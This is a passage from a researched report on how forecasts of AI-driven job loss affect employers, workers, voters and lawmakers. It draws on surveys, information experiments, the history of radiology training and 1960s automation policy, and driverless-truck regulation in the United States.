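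Job cuts were also common among large companies at the time. According to S&P Global, 994 of the companies in an index of the world's largest firms, or 83%, had fewer employees in January 2026 than a year earlier. Angelo (2026) reports on a survey by the research firm Gartner of 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. Many of these companies had cut staff whether or not they had adopted AI, and those that cut did not earn higher returns. When so many companies are shrinking, many executives asked about AI will use it to explain cuts that might have happened anyway.

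Other surveys from about the same time give wildly different answers:

- Richmond Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (2026) describes a survey of about 750 financial executives, most of whom answered in November and December 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that 44% of the firms planned some AI-related job cuts for 2026, but that these came to only about 0.4% of jobs.
- The accounting firm KPMG found that 9% of chief executives of large American companies planned AI-related cuts in 2026, while 55% expected AI to lead to more hiring, according to Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026).
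- The consultancy Mercer found that 99% of chief executives expected AI to lead to layoffs within two years, as Gizmodo's *99% of CEOs Expect AI-Driven Layoffs in the Next Two Years* reports.

The financial executives' answers are the most informative of these because they give the number of jobs cut. A cut of 0.4% is four jobs in every thousand, so almost half of firms can truthfully say that they are cutting jobs because of AI even though very few workers lose their jobs.

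McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* compares employers' predictions with their later reports. In 2025, 32% of those surveyed expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount within a year. A year later, only 14% said it had, and two-thirds reported little or no change. The two surveys may not have had the same respondents. Still, most of these forecasts apparently failed, even though forecasts about one's own staff should be among the easiest to fulfil because the organisation itself decides whether to make cuts. Despite this, a larger share of employers, 39%, now expects cuts in the coming year.

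Some employers seem to have acted too early. Careerminds, a firm that helps dismissed workers, studied employers that had laid people off because of AI (cited in Human Resources Director). Nearly a third had already rehired for between a quarter and a half of the roles they cut, and 35.6% had rehired for more than half. Some said their AI tools had needed more human help than they expected. Early cuts may also contribute to firms gaining less from AI than they hoped. Researchers writing in Fortune (2026) analysed millions of employees' reviews of their employers alongside companies' financial results, AI investments and layoffs. They found that AI-linked layoffs worsened employees' attitudes to AI, and that these attitudes were among the best predictors of whether AI made a firm more productive.

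Some employers may have held back on hiring because of what they expect from AI, which would fit the American and French data, where hiring of young people fell without a rise in layoffs. But we can't tell from the executives' survey how many employers have done so. The German experiment could have detected a large effect but did not.

### Workers who say they will retrain

Workers also respond to predictions, mostly by worrying. *Automatability of Occupations, Workers' Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train* (Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner, 2023) reports a survey of 3,012 employed Germans in the early summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. The survey used scores from the same institute as the tax-adviser experiment, but showed each worker in a randomly chosen group the score for their own occupation.

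Two-thirds of the workers had underestimated their score. The gap was widest in the most automatable occupations, where the median worker guessed 30% and the median score was 75%. Workers who saw their scores became slightly more concerned about their future. Those in highly automatable occupations also raised their estimated chance of taking a substantial training course within two years by 4.6 percentage points, from 37.6%, and their estimated chance of retraining for a different occupation by 5.2 points. Workers in less automatable occupations barely changed their plans, as we'd expect if people were responding sensibly to the news.

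However, when the researchers offered further information about courses and ways to pay for them, workers who had seen their scores asked for it no more often than the others. Asking would have taken very little effort, so this casts some doubt on the stated plans. Workers' most common reasons for not training were money, lack of support from their employer and lack of time. A forecast doesn't change any of these, which may explain why seeing the scores didn't lead more workers to ask.

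The economists Marta Golin and Christopher Rauh told people how likely they were to lose their jobs to automation. According to Brüll and colleagues, this raised support for redistribution but had limited effects on people's intentions to retrain. Reassuring people seems to change their plans no more than warning them does. Lergetporer and colleagues describe an experiment by Arntz and others in which people who learned that automation had caused no overall loss of jobs worried less but did not change their plans for their own working lives.

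### Radiologists after 2016

All these experiments used brief messages, and most measured the effects immediately. Radiology shows what happens over a longer period after a famous expert tells people to avoid an occupation. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would read medical images better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten.

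Some medical students said AI had discouraged them from choosing radiology. In a Canadian survey of 322 students, published by Bo Gong and colleagues in 2019, 68% thought AI would reduce the demand for radiologists. One-sixth of those who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice said that anxiety about AI had put them off. In a 2020 study of 484 British students by Cherry Sit and colleagues, 49% said AI made them less likely to consider radiology. These students were explaining their own choices, so their answers have the same weakness as the executives'. They had also heard predictions from many people besides Hinton.

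But a fall in student interest does not always mean fewer radiologists, because the number of training places also sets a limit. Suppose 1,500 students want 1,200 places and a prediction of automation scares away one-sixth of them. The remaining 1,250 can still fill every place, so the prediction changes who becomes a radiologist but not how many do. If only 1,300 students had wanted those places, losing one-sixth of them would have left more than 100 places empty.

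American hospitals went on training radiologists. In a 2025 article for the magazine *Works in Progress*, Deena Mousa reported that radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 places that year, and that vacancy rates for radiologists were also at a record high. Radiologists' average income was $520,000, 48% more than in 2015, or very roughly a tenth more after inflation. *The New York Times* reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had increased its radiology staff by 55% since Hinton's remark, to more than 400. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

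If the prediction had scared off enough students to keep training places empty, it might have helped to fulfil itself, even if developers had ignored it. A shortage of radiologists would have raised their pay and given hospitals more reason to buy machines, much as tomato growers bought harvesters after the braceros left.

Developers put a lot of effort into medical imaging. By Mousa's count, American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology by 2025, about three-quarters of all the medical AI devices they had cleared. But this is weak evidence that Hinton's prediction influenced developers. In 2012 he and two students had shown that neural networks could recognise objects in photographs far better than earlier methods. That advance made the products possible and also prompted the prediction, so both would have appeared even if nobody had listened to Hinton.

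Most of the products don't do what Hinton predicted, either. A typical one checks for a single problem, such as bleeding in the brain, and moves suspicious scans to the front of the queue for a radiologist to read. A few go further, such as software from the Lithuanian company Oxipit that received European approval in 2022 to report on healthy chest X-rays without a radiologist. But regulators, insurers and hospitals have mostly wanted a doctor to remain responsible. Radiologists also spend much of their time on other work, such as talking to patients and other doctors.

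The best-known prediction that AI would replace medical workers was thus followed mainly by tools that assist them. This is evidence against the idea that a prominent narrative determines what developers build. It is weaker evidence about what will happen next, because these figures end in 2025 and AI systems have improved a great deal since then.

### Following firms for three years

Radiology is a single occupation, and there was no comparable group of hospitals that hadn't heard the prediction. A better test would compare firms that were told of such a prediction with firms that weren't, over several years. Two studies already use parts of this method. *An Experiment on AI Adoption*, a registered trial, tells firms how many others have adopted AI, asks some of them about their own adoption a year later, and may also use official employment records. *The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and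 colleagues, 2025) had a suitably large sample of about 3,000 Italian firms and told half of them how many of their competitors used AI and robots.

Suppose researchers recruit 6,000 firms, including insurers, accountants and call centres, and divide them at random into three groups. Firms in the first group receive a neutrally presented score for how easily their main occupations could be automated. Firms in the second group receive the same kind of score within a story about rivals replacing their staff. The third group receives neither. The researchers repeat the messages every few months and make sure they reach the people who decide on staff and software.

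Official records would then show how many people each firm employs. If three-year employment growth has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across firms, the margin of error for the difference between two groups of 2,000 firms would be about 1.2 points. If the story led a tenth of firms to cut a fifth of their staff, average employment would fall by 2 points, which the trial would probably detect. The trial would miss the much smaller cuts that the financial executives described.

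The researchers would also need to record when each firm stopped hiring or dismissed people, when it bought an AI system, and when that system began to do the work. If firms that heard the prediction cut staff before they had a working system, the prediction alone would have changed employment. If they bought AI sooner but cut staff only once it worked, the prediction would have sped up adoption, and the technology would have caused the cuts. If firms that hadn't heard the prediction reached the same staffing levels by the third year, the prediction would have changed only when the cuts happened.

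## Do warnings about job loss change what the public wants from government?

The first part of the policy claim is that warnings about job loss change what voters want. Researchers have tested this with information experiments, and the results seem to conflict. In the largest recent experiment, a warning clearly raised the share of people who wanted politicians to act. In several others, warnings did not change people's views on particular policies, even when they made people more worried.

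### A warning from an invented politician

For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. They randomly assigned people to read nothing or one of three statements by an invented politician. In the pessimistic statement, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic one, he or she predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation. In the balanced one, the politician said the future was uncertain and promised some protection for workers and some promotion of AI and automation. People who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue.

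Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and wrote two arguments for their answer. Among people who had read no statement, 64% wanted intervention. The table shows how each statement changed the answers, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
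| Gives a pro-market argument | +8.3 | +2.9 | No clear effect |
| Supports tax credits for innovation | +3.3 | +3.6 | No clear effect |
| Would sign a petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | No clear effect |

The 6.7-point rise in demand for intervention is better evidence of a change of mind than the 12.1-point rise in mentions of job loss, because people who had just read about job losses and answered questions on the text were likely to mention them. But the statement combined a forecast with a promise of help, so we can't tell which one people were responding to. The effect was 10.8 points in Italy, 6.3 in the United States and 2.7 in Germany, where it could be due to chance, although Battiston and colleagues describe the results as similar in all three countries.

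Respondents could also choose any number of policies from a list of nine. All three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for redistribution, education and constraints on large technology companies. Reading any politician's statement about AI seems to have made people a little more favourable to most kinds of action. The statement's content mattered more for a tax on robots, which readers of the pessimistic statement supported more than readers of the optimistic one. However, neither group differed clearly from people who had read nothing.

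### Forty-three per cent would sign, three per cent did

Battiston and colleagues also posted three petitions on Change.org, one matching each of the three statements. Almost 43% of respondents said they would sign one, but only about 3% did. Part of the gap may be because the survey company did not let the researchers show the link until the end of the questionnaire. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one.

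The optimistic and balanced statements made people less willing to sign, but the warning did not, despite the paper's subtitle, "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential". The fall came mainly from people who had expressed no clear opinion about AI and jobs earlier in the survey. They probably saw less reason to demand anything after reading that AI will create jobs, or that nobody knows what it will do.

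The statements also tended to weaken the opinions people already held. The pessimistic statement mostly raised concern about job losses among people who had been hopeful, and the optimistic one mostly reassured people who had been gloomy. Among people who read the optimistic or balanced statement, those who still wanted to sign a petition were more likely to choose the balanced one. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why parties rarely campaign on AI, since a party gains little when its arguments move voters toward the middle.

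These results concern what people said they would sign. The researchers could not link the actual signatures to the statements people had read. So few people signed that a drop proportional to the one in the survey would have lowered the share who signed only from about 3% to 2.8%.

### Warnings that did not change policy preferences

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether warnings about job loss have more effect when the predicted date is closer. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) describes their experiment with 2,440 American adults. Three groups were told that experts expected AI to cause widespread job loss, with a different date for each group (2026, 2030 or 2060), and a fourth group read no forecast. Taken together, the forecasts made people more concerned about unemployment caused by technology, but did not change support for a universal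 basic income, limits on automation or funding for retraining. The closer dates had no more effect than the distant one.

UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 forecast clearly raised worry about job loss by itself. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more credible. They ran the survey in March 2024, when a prediction that AI would replace software engineers, teachers and nurses within two years probably sounded far-fetched. If people didn't believe that prediction, their responses to it are a poor test of whether urgency matters.

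*Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (Ladreit, 2022) tested the effect of a news story rather than a forecast. In August and September 2022, 2,977 Americans read about a food manufacturer that was laying off 20% of its workers. Some read that machines would take over part of the production, and others read the same story with no cause given. Naming automation as the cause did not change support for retraining, financial help for displaced workers, taxes on firms, regulation, tariffs or limits on immigration. It made people more pessimistic about technology's effect on American workers, but not about their own jobs.

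Both groups in Ladreit's experiment read about layoffs, so it tested whether people react differently to job losses when machines cause them. It can't show whether reading about the losses had already made both groups want more help from government. Support for retraining and financial help was also close to 75% in the group whose story gave no cause, which left less room for it to rise.

Zhang had found much the same in three earlier experiments, reported in *No rage against machines* (Berkman Klein Center, 2019). Raising awareness of automation did not increase support for policies to prepare workers. It also did not reduce opposition to globalisation, though it might have been expected to do so among people who blame foreign trade for job losses.

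### Who gains from the machines

In *Automation and the future of work*, Jeffrey (2021) used an experiment with 2,500 people in Britain to test whether adding an accusation to a forecast of job losses changes support for redistribution. Support stayed the same or fell when people felt more vulnerable to automation, but it rose when Jeffrey added rhetoric that made the resulting inequality seem unfair. According to the Institute for the Future of Work's *Automation and the future of work*, the rhetoric argued that the rich benefit from automation at workers' expense. The rhetoric had the strongest effect on more educated people.

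This fits one of Ladreit's findings. Of the people who read about layoffs with no cause given, 35.7% thought firms were justified in replacing workers with robots that do better work at lower cost. Naming automation as the cause raised that share by 4.2 percentage points. People apparently saw automation as an ordinary business decision, at least when nobody told them otherwise.

However, *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss* (Magistro, Loewen and colleagues, 2024) found that what people read about automation changed their sense of fairness but not their policy preferences. The study surveyed about 8,000 people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States in March 2022 about a manufacturer introducing new technology. One group read only about the downsides, including a worker's warning that up to 150 people would lose their jobs. A second group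 read in general terms that some jobs would go, others would appear and prices might fall. A third saw tables with specific numbers for jobs, wages and prices.

Support for eight policies, from basic income to a tax on automation, was the same among people who read only about the costs, those who read the general description and those who saw numbers. Retraining was the favourite in all three groups. The groups did differ on how fair they thought the firm's decision was. On a five-point scale, the average rating was 3.23 among those who read only about the costs, 3.68 among those who read the general description and 3.37 among those who saw numbers. Prices mattered most, with a 50% price cut raising the average rating from 3.19 to 3.52.

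The two studies may differ because they concern different kinds of unfairness. Magistro and colleagues asked whether one firm had acted fairly, and a person can resent a firm's decision without wanting a new law. Jeffrey's rhetoric concerned how society divides the gains between rich people and workers, and redistribution is an obvious remedy for that. If this is right, a story about a claims handler losing their job would change few votes if it focused on the software, but more if it focused on shareholders. Whether a politician could use a forecast of job loss to build support for redistribution would then depend on who gets the blame.

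### When the threat is to your own job

People may also ignore warnings because they think the losses will fall on others. Even the pessimistic statement in Battiston and colleagues' experiment did not raise people's estimates of their own chance of losing a job to technology. If this were the main reason, information about a person's own risk should change policy views more than general warnings do, but the evidence is mixed.

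As Ladreit recounts, Zhang told Americans how likely they were to lose their own jobs to automation, and found no change in their views on redistribution, immigration or trade. However, Golin and Rauh's similar experiment, described earlier, found greater support for redistribution (*The Impact of Fear of Automation*). In *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, researchers showed people news about how technology would affect either routine or white-collar work. The researchers expected support for regulation to rise most among people who read about their own type of work, but the news had only modest effects on average.

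A personal threat may matter more for which policy people prefer. In a 2025 experiment by Massimo Anelli and others, described by Battiston and colleagues, workers watched videos of language models doing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The videos affected support for restrictive policies, such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Similarly, in the Spanish experiment reported in *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022), information about technological risks raised support for protecting workers by slowing the technology down, but not for compensating them.

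A claims handler who watches a model assess a repair estimate may care more about keeping the job than about receiving a benefit after losing it. But most surveys that found no effect of warnings also asked about limits or taxes on automation, so the distinction between protecting jobs and compensating people who lose them explains only some of the differences in results.

Using AI also changed what people wanted from government. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) recruited 1,041 working-age people in Britain who had ChatGPT accounts. In July 2023 they asked about half of them to use it to improve an email, judge two arguments and answer questions about a difficult text. The rest did the same tasks without it. Those who used ChatGPT were no more afraid of losing their jobs, and they were 7 to 10 points less likely to see AI as a serious threat to humanity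 or to want government limits on it. But they were more supportive of government-provided training and placed themselves further to the left.

Haslberger and colleagues suggest that people who found ChatGPT useful expected to benefit from it but worried about others. They did not test this explanation directly. If it is correct, support for helping workers can grow without anyone feeling personally threatened.

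Longer use may be less reassuring. Hartley and colleagues found that American workers who used AI ten more hours a week rated their chance of losing their job to it about 3 percentage points higher, even compared with people in similar occupations. The researchers didn't assign anyone to use AI, so workers in threatened jobs may simply use it more. The most fearful workers were also more likely to use AI for work such as programming and mathematics, while the less fearful used it more for writing, which is closer to what Haslberger and colleagues asked people to do.

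### Doubts about democracy

A warning could also affect politics by making people think that government can't help them. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) uses a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. People who thought AI destroys more jobs than it creates were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology, even after adjusting for other attitudes and personal circumstances. The data came from 2021, according to ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy*, and the average answer was 3.16 on a five-point scale, only slightly towards job destruction.

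Granulo and colleagues then ran experiments with 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States. Some read about a future in which AI replaces human labour, and others read about one in which it creates jobs. The first group reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and less willingness to take part in decisions about AI. ScienceBlog describes the effect as "very large".

The experiments compared two stories, so they don't show how much of the difference in trust came from the bad story lowering it and how much from the good story raising it. Both stories described the future, so some people may have been predicting how such a future would affect trust rather than reporting a loss of trust today. LMU Munich's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026) quotes Granulo as suggesting that people's beliefs might change if they heard that democratic choices can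 still shape AI's future.

The result on engagement seems to contradict the petition experiment, in which readers of the pessimistic statement were almost 4 points more willing to sign than readers of the optimistic one. This may be because the pessimistic politician in Battiston and colleagues' experiment promised to protect workers. People may want to act on a danger if they also hear of a remedy, and give up otherwise. No experiment has compared the same warning with and without a promise of help. The two teams also measured different actions, and signing a petition takes less effort than joining a debate about technology policy.

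If warnings do reduce engagement, they could have less effect on policy, because more people would want politicians to intervene but fewer would press them to do it.

### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in what they asked. Battiston and colleagues found their largest effect on policy views when they asked whether politicians should intervene at all, while most of the studies that found no effect asked about particular measures. When Battiston and colleagues asked about particular measures, they also found small effects. Warnings evidently make the problem seem more pressing to people without giving them a reason to prefer a particular solution.

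Menon and Zhang's sample was small enough that their survey could easily have missed a change of 3 or 4 points. If their four groups were equal, each had about 610 people, and the margin of error for comparing two groups on a yes-or-no question is around 5.6 points. Ladreit's estimates were more precise, with a margin of about 0.08 standard deviations. A rise of 6.7 points in a share of 64% is about 0.14 standard deviations, so Ladreit would probably have detected an effect that large on support for social policies, but not one of 3 points.

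An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. If a message raises support for a policy by 5 points in half the population and lowers it by 5 in the other half, the average effect is zero. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022) gave Americans and Germans scientific information about the likely effects of automation on work. The information reduced their concerns, but it shifted their policy preferences in opposite directions depending on what they had believed before.

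New warnings about job loss can have only a limited effect because many people already believe them. Two-thirds of the people in Battiston and colleagues' comparison group already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and that view has since become more common in American polls. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 and found strong support for regulating AI in every country. Support did not vary significantly by occupation.

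People's existing beliefs about AI are also more closely linked to their policy preferences than the experiments might suggest. In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, 37.5% of respondents thought AI replaces workers' skills and harms workers and consumers, and they favoured taxing and regulating it. Another 33.5% thought AI complements workers' skills, and they preferred measures that help workers adapt. Years of hearing one account of AI may have produced these preferences, which the experiments' two minutes of reading can't do. But people who already favoured regulation may also have been more likely to believe that AI does harm.

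Fieldwork dates do not seem to explain much of the difference between the studies' results. The surveys by Menon and Zhang and by Battiston and colleagues were only seven months apart, both after ChatGPT had become famous, but their main results differ. Jeffrey found an effect of rhetoric years before language models threatened office jobs. The dates matter more for whether the results still hold, because most of these teams did their fieldwork before 2025.

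### What remains after the survey

Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their respondents again about two months later. They found no remaining difference in demand for intervention or support for any policy between people who had read different statements. But with about 750 people in each group, the margin of error was about 5 points, so they could have missed an effect that had faded by half. Between the two surveys, Donald Trump won the American presidential election and Germany's government fell, and either event may have outweighed the effect of a short text about AI.

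Repeated warnings might have more effect than one short text, but repetition doesn't guarantee persuasion. In a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), an AI assistant argued for one side of political questions, including universal basic income, and people's views changed little. The assistant did not warn people about their jobs, so the result shows only that weeks of argument can fail to persuade.

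Real job losses might make people more receptive to warnings. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an opinion essay from May 2026, argues that Americans are anxious about AI but do not yet rank it among their 20 most important issues. It predicts a backlash if unemployment rises by at least 2 percentage points, a threshold it describes as arbitrary, and a clear public narrative blames AI. If a narrative needs visible unemployment to become politically powerful, that would explain why surveys find widespread worry but few signatures.

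Newer experiments could show whether people respond differently now. In June 2026, Bottan and Preuss planned to show each of 1,500 people a video about technology that replaces workers, technology that complements them, or an unrelated topic (*AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, 2026). Researchers at the University of Cagliari scheduled a similar comparison, *Perceptions on AI in the Italian labor market*, to run until May 2026, adding a scenario in which workers need new skills. Neither team's registration includes results.

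Scartascini (2025), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence and Labor Displacement*, registered a survey of 4,147 people in Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and Mexico. Some respondents see a headline warning that AI could eliminate up to 60% of jobs. Others see a headline about slow change, one about the end of pointless jobs, or no headline. They must then choose between making firms keep their workers, taxing people who still have jobs to support those who don't, and leaving the labour market alone. This question is more demanding than those in most earlier surveys, which let people support every policy at once, at no cost to themselves. This registration, too, gives no results.

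## Do warnings about job loss become law?

Voters who want politicians to act on AI still need a legislature to pass a bill and a president or governor to sign it. Researchers can't easily run an experiment to test whether warnings lead to laws, because a country has only one legislature and everyone in it hears much the same warnings. The best evidence comes from three periods in which Americans feared that machines would take their jobs: the automation scare of the 1950s and 1960s, the dispute over self-driving trucks since 2017, and the debate about AI since 2025. Legislators had other reasons to act. Unemployment was sometimes high, and unions, employers and professional associations lobbied for laws that suited them.

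### Retraining workers whom machines had replaced

After the Korean War ended in 1953, American unemployment rose in each recession and never fell all the way back. *MDTA*, Kremen's history of the 1962 training law, gives the rate as 3.9% in 1947 and 5.7% in 1960. The recession of 1957-58 drew attention to the problem, and many people blamed automation. At congressional hearings on the subject, Walter Buckingham, who ran a school of industrial management, said "the worker displaced is not fired. He is the one who is not hired." Economists now say something similar about young Americans in occupations exposed to AI.

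The press took up the theme. In February 1961, Time's *The Automation Jobless* reported that chemical companies had cut production jobs by 3% since 1956 while raising output by 27%. Employment at car companies fell from 746,000 in 1955 to 614,000 by the first winter of the 1960s. But the country was also at the end of a ten-month recession. Unemployment rose from 5.0% in June 1959 to 7.1% in May 1961, according to Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2014). Readers therefore could not tell how many of the lost jobs would return when the economy recovered.

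Congress had been arguing about a remedy since 1955, when Senator Paul Douglas proposed federal aid for regions with persistent unemployment, such as coal towns. President Dwight Eisenhower vetoed versions of the bill in 1958 and 1960, mainly because he thought it would spend too much and take responsibility away from local governments. Unemployment was the chief issue in the 1958 election, in which the Democrats took 49 House seats and 12 Senate seats from the Republicans. A special Senate committee then held hearings in 12 states and recommended a national training programme. John F. Kennedy campaigned against Eisenhower's vetoes, won the presidency, and signed the Area Redevelopment Act in May 1961.

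The Manpower Development and Training Act followed in March 1962. It paid to train unemployed people in new skills, and gave some of them an allowance while they trained. The idea came from William Cooper, who supervised trade and industrial education in Pennsylvania. His state had retrained unemployed workers since 1952, and had 28,000 people in training in 1958. In late 1959 Cooper suggested a national version to Senator Joseph Clark, and drafted the bill at the Washington headquarters of the American Vocational Association.

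Kennedy's officials wanted the Department of Labor to run the training instead. The association responded with 34 amendments, and a Senate subcommittee accepted 20, which put state vocational boards and the federal education department back in charge. The Senate passed the bill 60 to 31 and the House passed it 354 to 62. Liberals could support retraining because it helped the unemployed, and conservatives could support it because it moved people off benefits and into work.

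Unions feared automation, but they did not press hard for this law. Their lobbyists cared more about measures to raise total spending in the economy, and the building unions worried that federal training would interfere with their apprenticeships. The main labour federation became active only when the two departments began to fight over control of the programme.

The U.S. Department of Labor's *Eras of the New Frontier and the Great Society 1961-1969* links both laws to a widespread fear that automation would cause massive and permanent unemployment. That fear probably influenced the training law's contents more than its passage. Clark's original bill was for unemployed heads of families over 30 with at least five years' experience, who fit the story of machines replacing skilled workers. But Congress had held hearings on automation in 1955, when unemployment was lower, and passed no such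 law. It acted after several years of high unemployment, a change of president, and a campaign by educators who already had a programme to offer.

The story that machines were replacing workers' skills was also a poor guide to who needed help. Within a year, government researchers noticed that many applicants had very little schooling, and over the 1960s the programme shifted toward disadvantaged workers who had never learned a skill that a machine could replace.

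### A commission that rejected the diagnosis

In 1964, a group of 35 mostly left-wing intellectuals, activists and technologists sent President Lyndon Johnson an open letter called "The Triple Revolution". The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with automatic machines. The signatories thought cybernation would soon produce almost unlimited goods with little human labour. They believed jobs could then no longer distribute income, so they asked for a guaranteed income for everyone. Their evidence included three years in which productivity had grown by more than 3.5%, a rate they expected to rise further, according to The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020).

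That August, Congress created a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. McGee's *Confronting Automation* describes an "automation panic" in which interest groups demanded action but disagreed about what it should be. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought the commission's job was to "exorcise the specter of technological unemployment". The commission's 14 members included the car workers' leader Walter Reuther, the economist Robert Solow and Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM. Because IBM sold computers, Watson took no part in recommendations about them.

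*Technology and the American Economy*, the February 1966 report of the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, rejected both the idea that paid work was about to become obsolete and the complacent view that technology caused no serious problems. The commission found that output per hour had grown by 2% a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War and by 3.2% a year from 1947 to 1965, a real acceleration but not a sharp break. Its studies suggested that a major discovery took about 14 years to reach the market and perhaps five more to have a large economic effect, so anything that would matter much by 1976 should already have been visible.

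Their account of unemployment starts from simple arithmetic. Unemployment stays level when

*output growth = growth in output per hour + labour force growth − decline in average hours*

If output per hour rises by 3% a year, the labour force grows by 1.5%, and average hours fall by 0.5%, the economy has to grow by 4% a year to keep unemployment from rising. The commission estimated that an extra 0.4 percentage points of growth a year between 1953 and 1960 would have prevented the rise in unemployment.

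The equation can't show whether machines had raised productivity too fast or spending had grown too slowly. The commission blamed spending because unemployment fell after the government cut taxes and spent more. Growth rose above 4.5% a year, and unemployment fell from 5.6% to 4.1% by the end of 1965, although companies kept automating. This is good evidence that slow growth in spending had kept overall unemployment high. The commission concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work", but accepted that technology still determined which workers lost their jobs, and where.

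Although its members disagreed with the authors of "The Triple Revolution" about automation, they also recommended a minimum income for families. Their other proposals included

- government jobs for people who could not find work elsewhere,
- 14 years of free public education,
- a national computer system to match workers with vacancies, and
- permanent help with moving costs for families in declining areas.

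Reuther and two other union leaders agreed with most of this but complained that the report lacked urgency. They also wanted national economic planning, which the commission did not recommend.

Most of the larger proposals were not adopted at the time. Conversable Economist notes that unemployment was around 5% when Johnson signed the law creating the commission and 3.8% when it reported. By then officials were more worried about inflation and the Vietnam War. Bunk History attributes the outcome to economic shifts and political caution. Congress later took up two related measures, though neither was mainly a response to automation. President Richard Nixon's plan for a minimum family income passed the House in 1970 but failed in the Senate. In 1971, after unemployment had risen again, Congress funded public jobs.

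The 1970s give more support to the view that narratives matter. The American Interest argues that automation began to hit industry hard after the recession of 1973-74, when hardly anyone was still debating it, and that politicians blamed foreign competition instead. The Trade Act of 1974 made it easier for workers who had lost their jobs to imports to get extra benefits and training. Workers who had lost the same jobs to machines had no equivalent programme. The accepted explanation for job losses seems to have affected who got help, though unions in industries that competed with imports had also lobbied for protection.

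### The truck driver's seat

Self-driving trucks are a different test case because the warnings came long before any job losses. In 2018 the presidential candidate Andrew Yang predicted that autonomous vehicles would put a million truck drivers out of work within a few years. Aurora, the first company to run regular driverless freight trips on American highways, began only in 2025. Unemployment among drivers therefore can't explain the political response. But drivers had a large union with experienced lobbyists, which few office workers have.

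In 2017, Congress considered two bills to help companies deploy self-driving vehicles. The House passed the SELF DRIVE Act in September, and a Senate committee approved the AV START Act in October. Both would have allowed many more exemptions from federal safety standards and limited what states could regulate. The Teamsters union, which represents many truck drivers, lobbied to keep trucks out of the bills, while the trucking industry and the Senate committee's Republican chairman, John Thune, wanted them included. The union won, and both bills covered only vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds, which excludes almost all freight trucks.

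This success was limited. Neither bill became law, because the Senate bill stalled over safety and people's right to sue. Even if it had passed, excluding trucks from the bill would not have banned driverless trucks. Companies could still have run them in any state that allowed it, and Texas had passed a law permitting driverless vehicles that same year.

Restrictions were harder to enact. In 2023, California's legislature passed a bill requiring a trained human operator in every self-driving vehicle over 10,000 pounds, with a state Senate vote of 36 to 2. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that state regulators already had the powers they needed, and asked the state's labour agency to look for ways to soften the effect on jobs. He vetoed a similar bill in 2024. Kentucky enacted an operator requirement that year in a law that opened its roads to driverless vehicles, but the requirement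 covered only the heaviest trucks and expired at the end of July 2026.

California has since moved the other way. Companies could not previously get permits there for self-driving vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). In April, the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules that allow such permits and set training standards for people who drive or assist the vehicles remotely. Union leaders called the decision "reckless", according to FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?*, while several companies that make self-driving systems welcomed it.

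In August, the Teamsters sued the California DMV over rules that let companies seek permits to test and deploy driverless trucks (CBS News, *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*, 2026). The union says the rules could eventually cause about 400,000 people to lose their jobs (Bonk, *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*, 2026). This forecast comes from a party to the lawsuit, and the state had by then only begun to allow tests. Aurora and its competitor Kodiak were among the first companies to receive approval (Lockridge, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*, 2026). DiFeliciantonio (*Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*, 2026) expects the dispute to fall to California's next governor, who will have to weigh labour's concerns against a priority of the technology industry.

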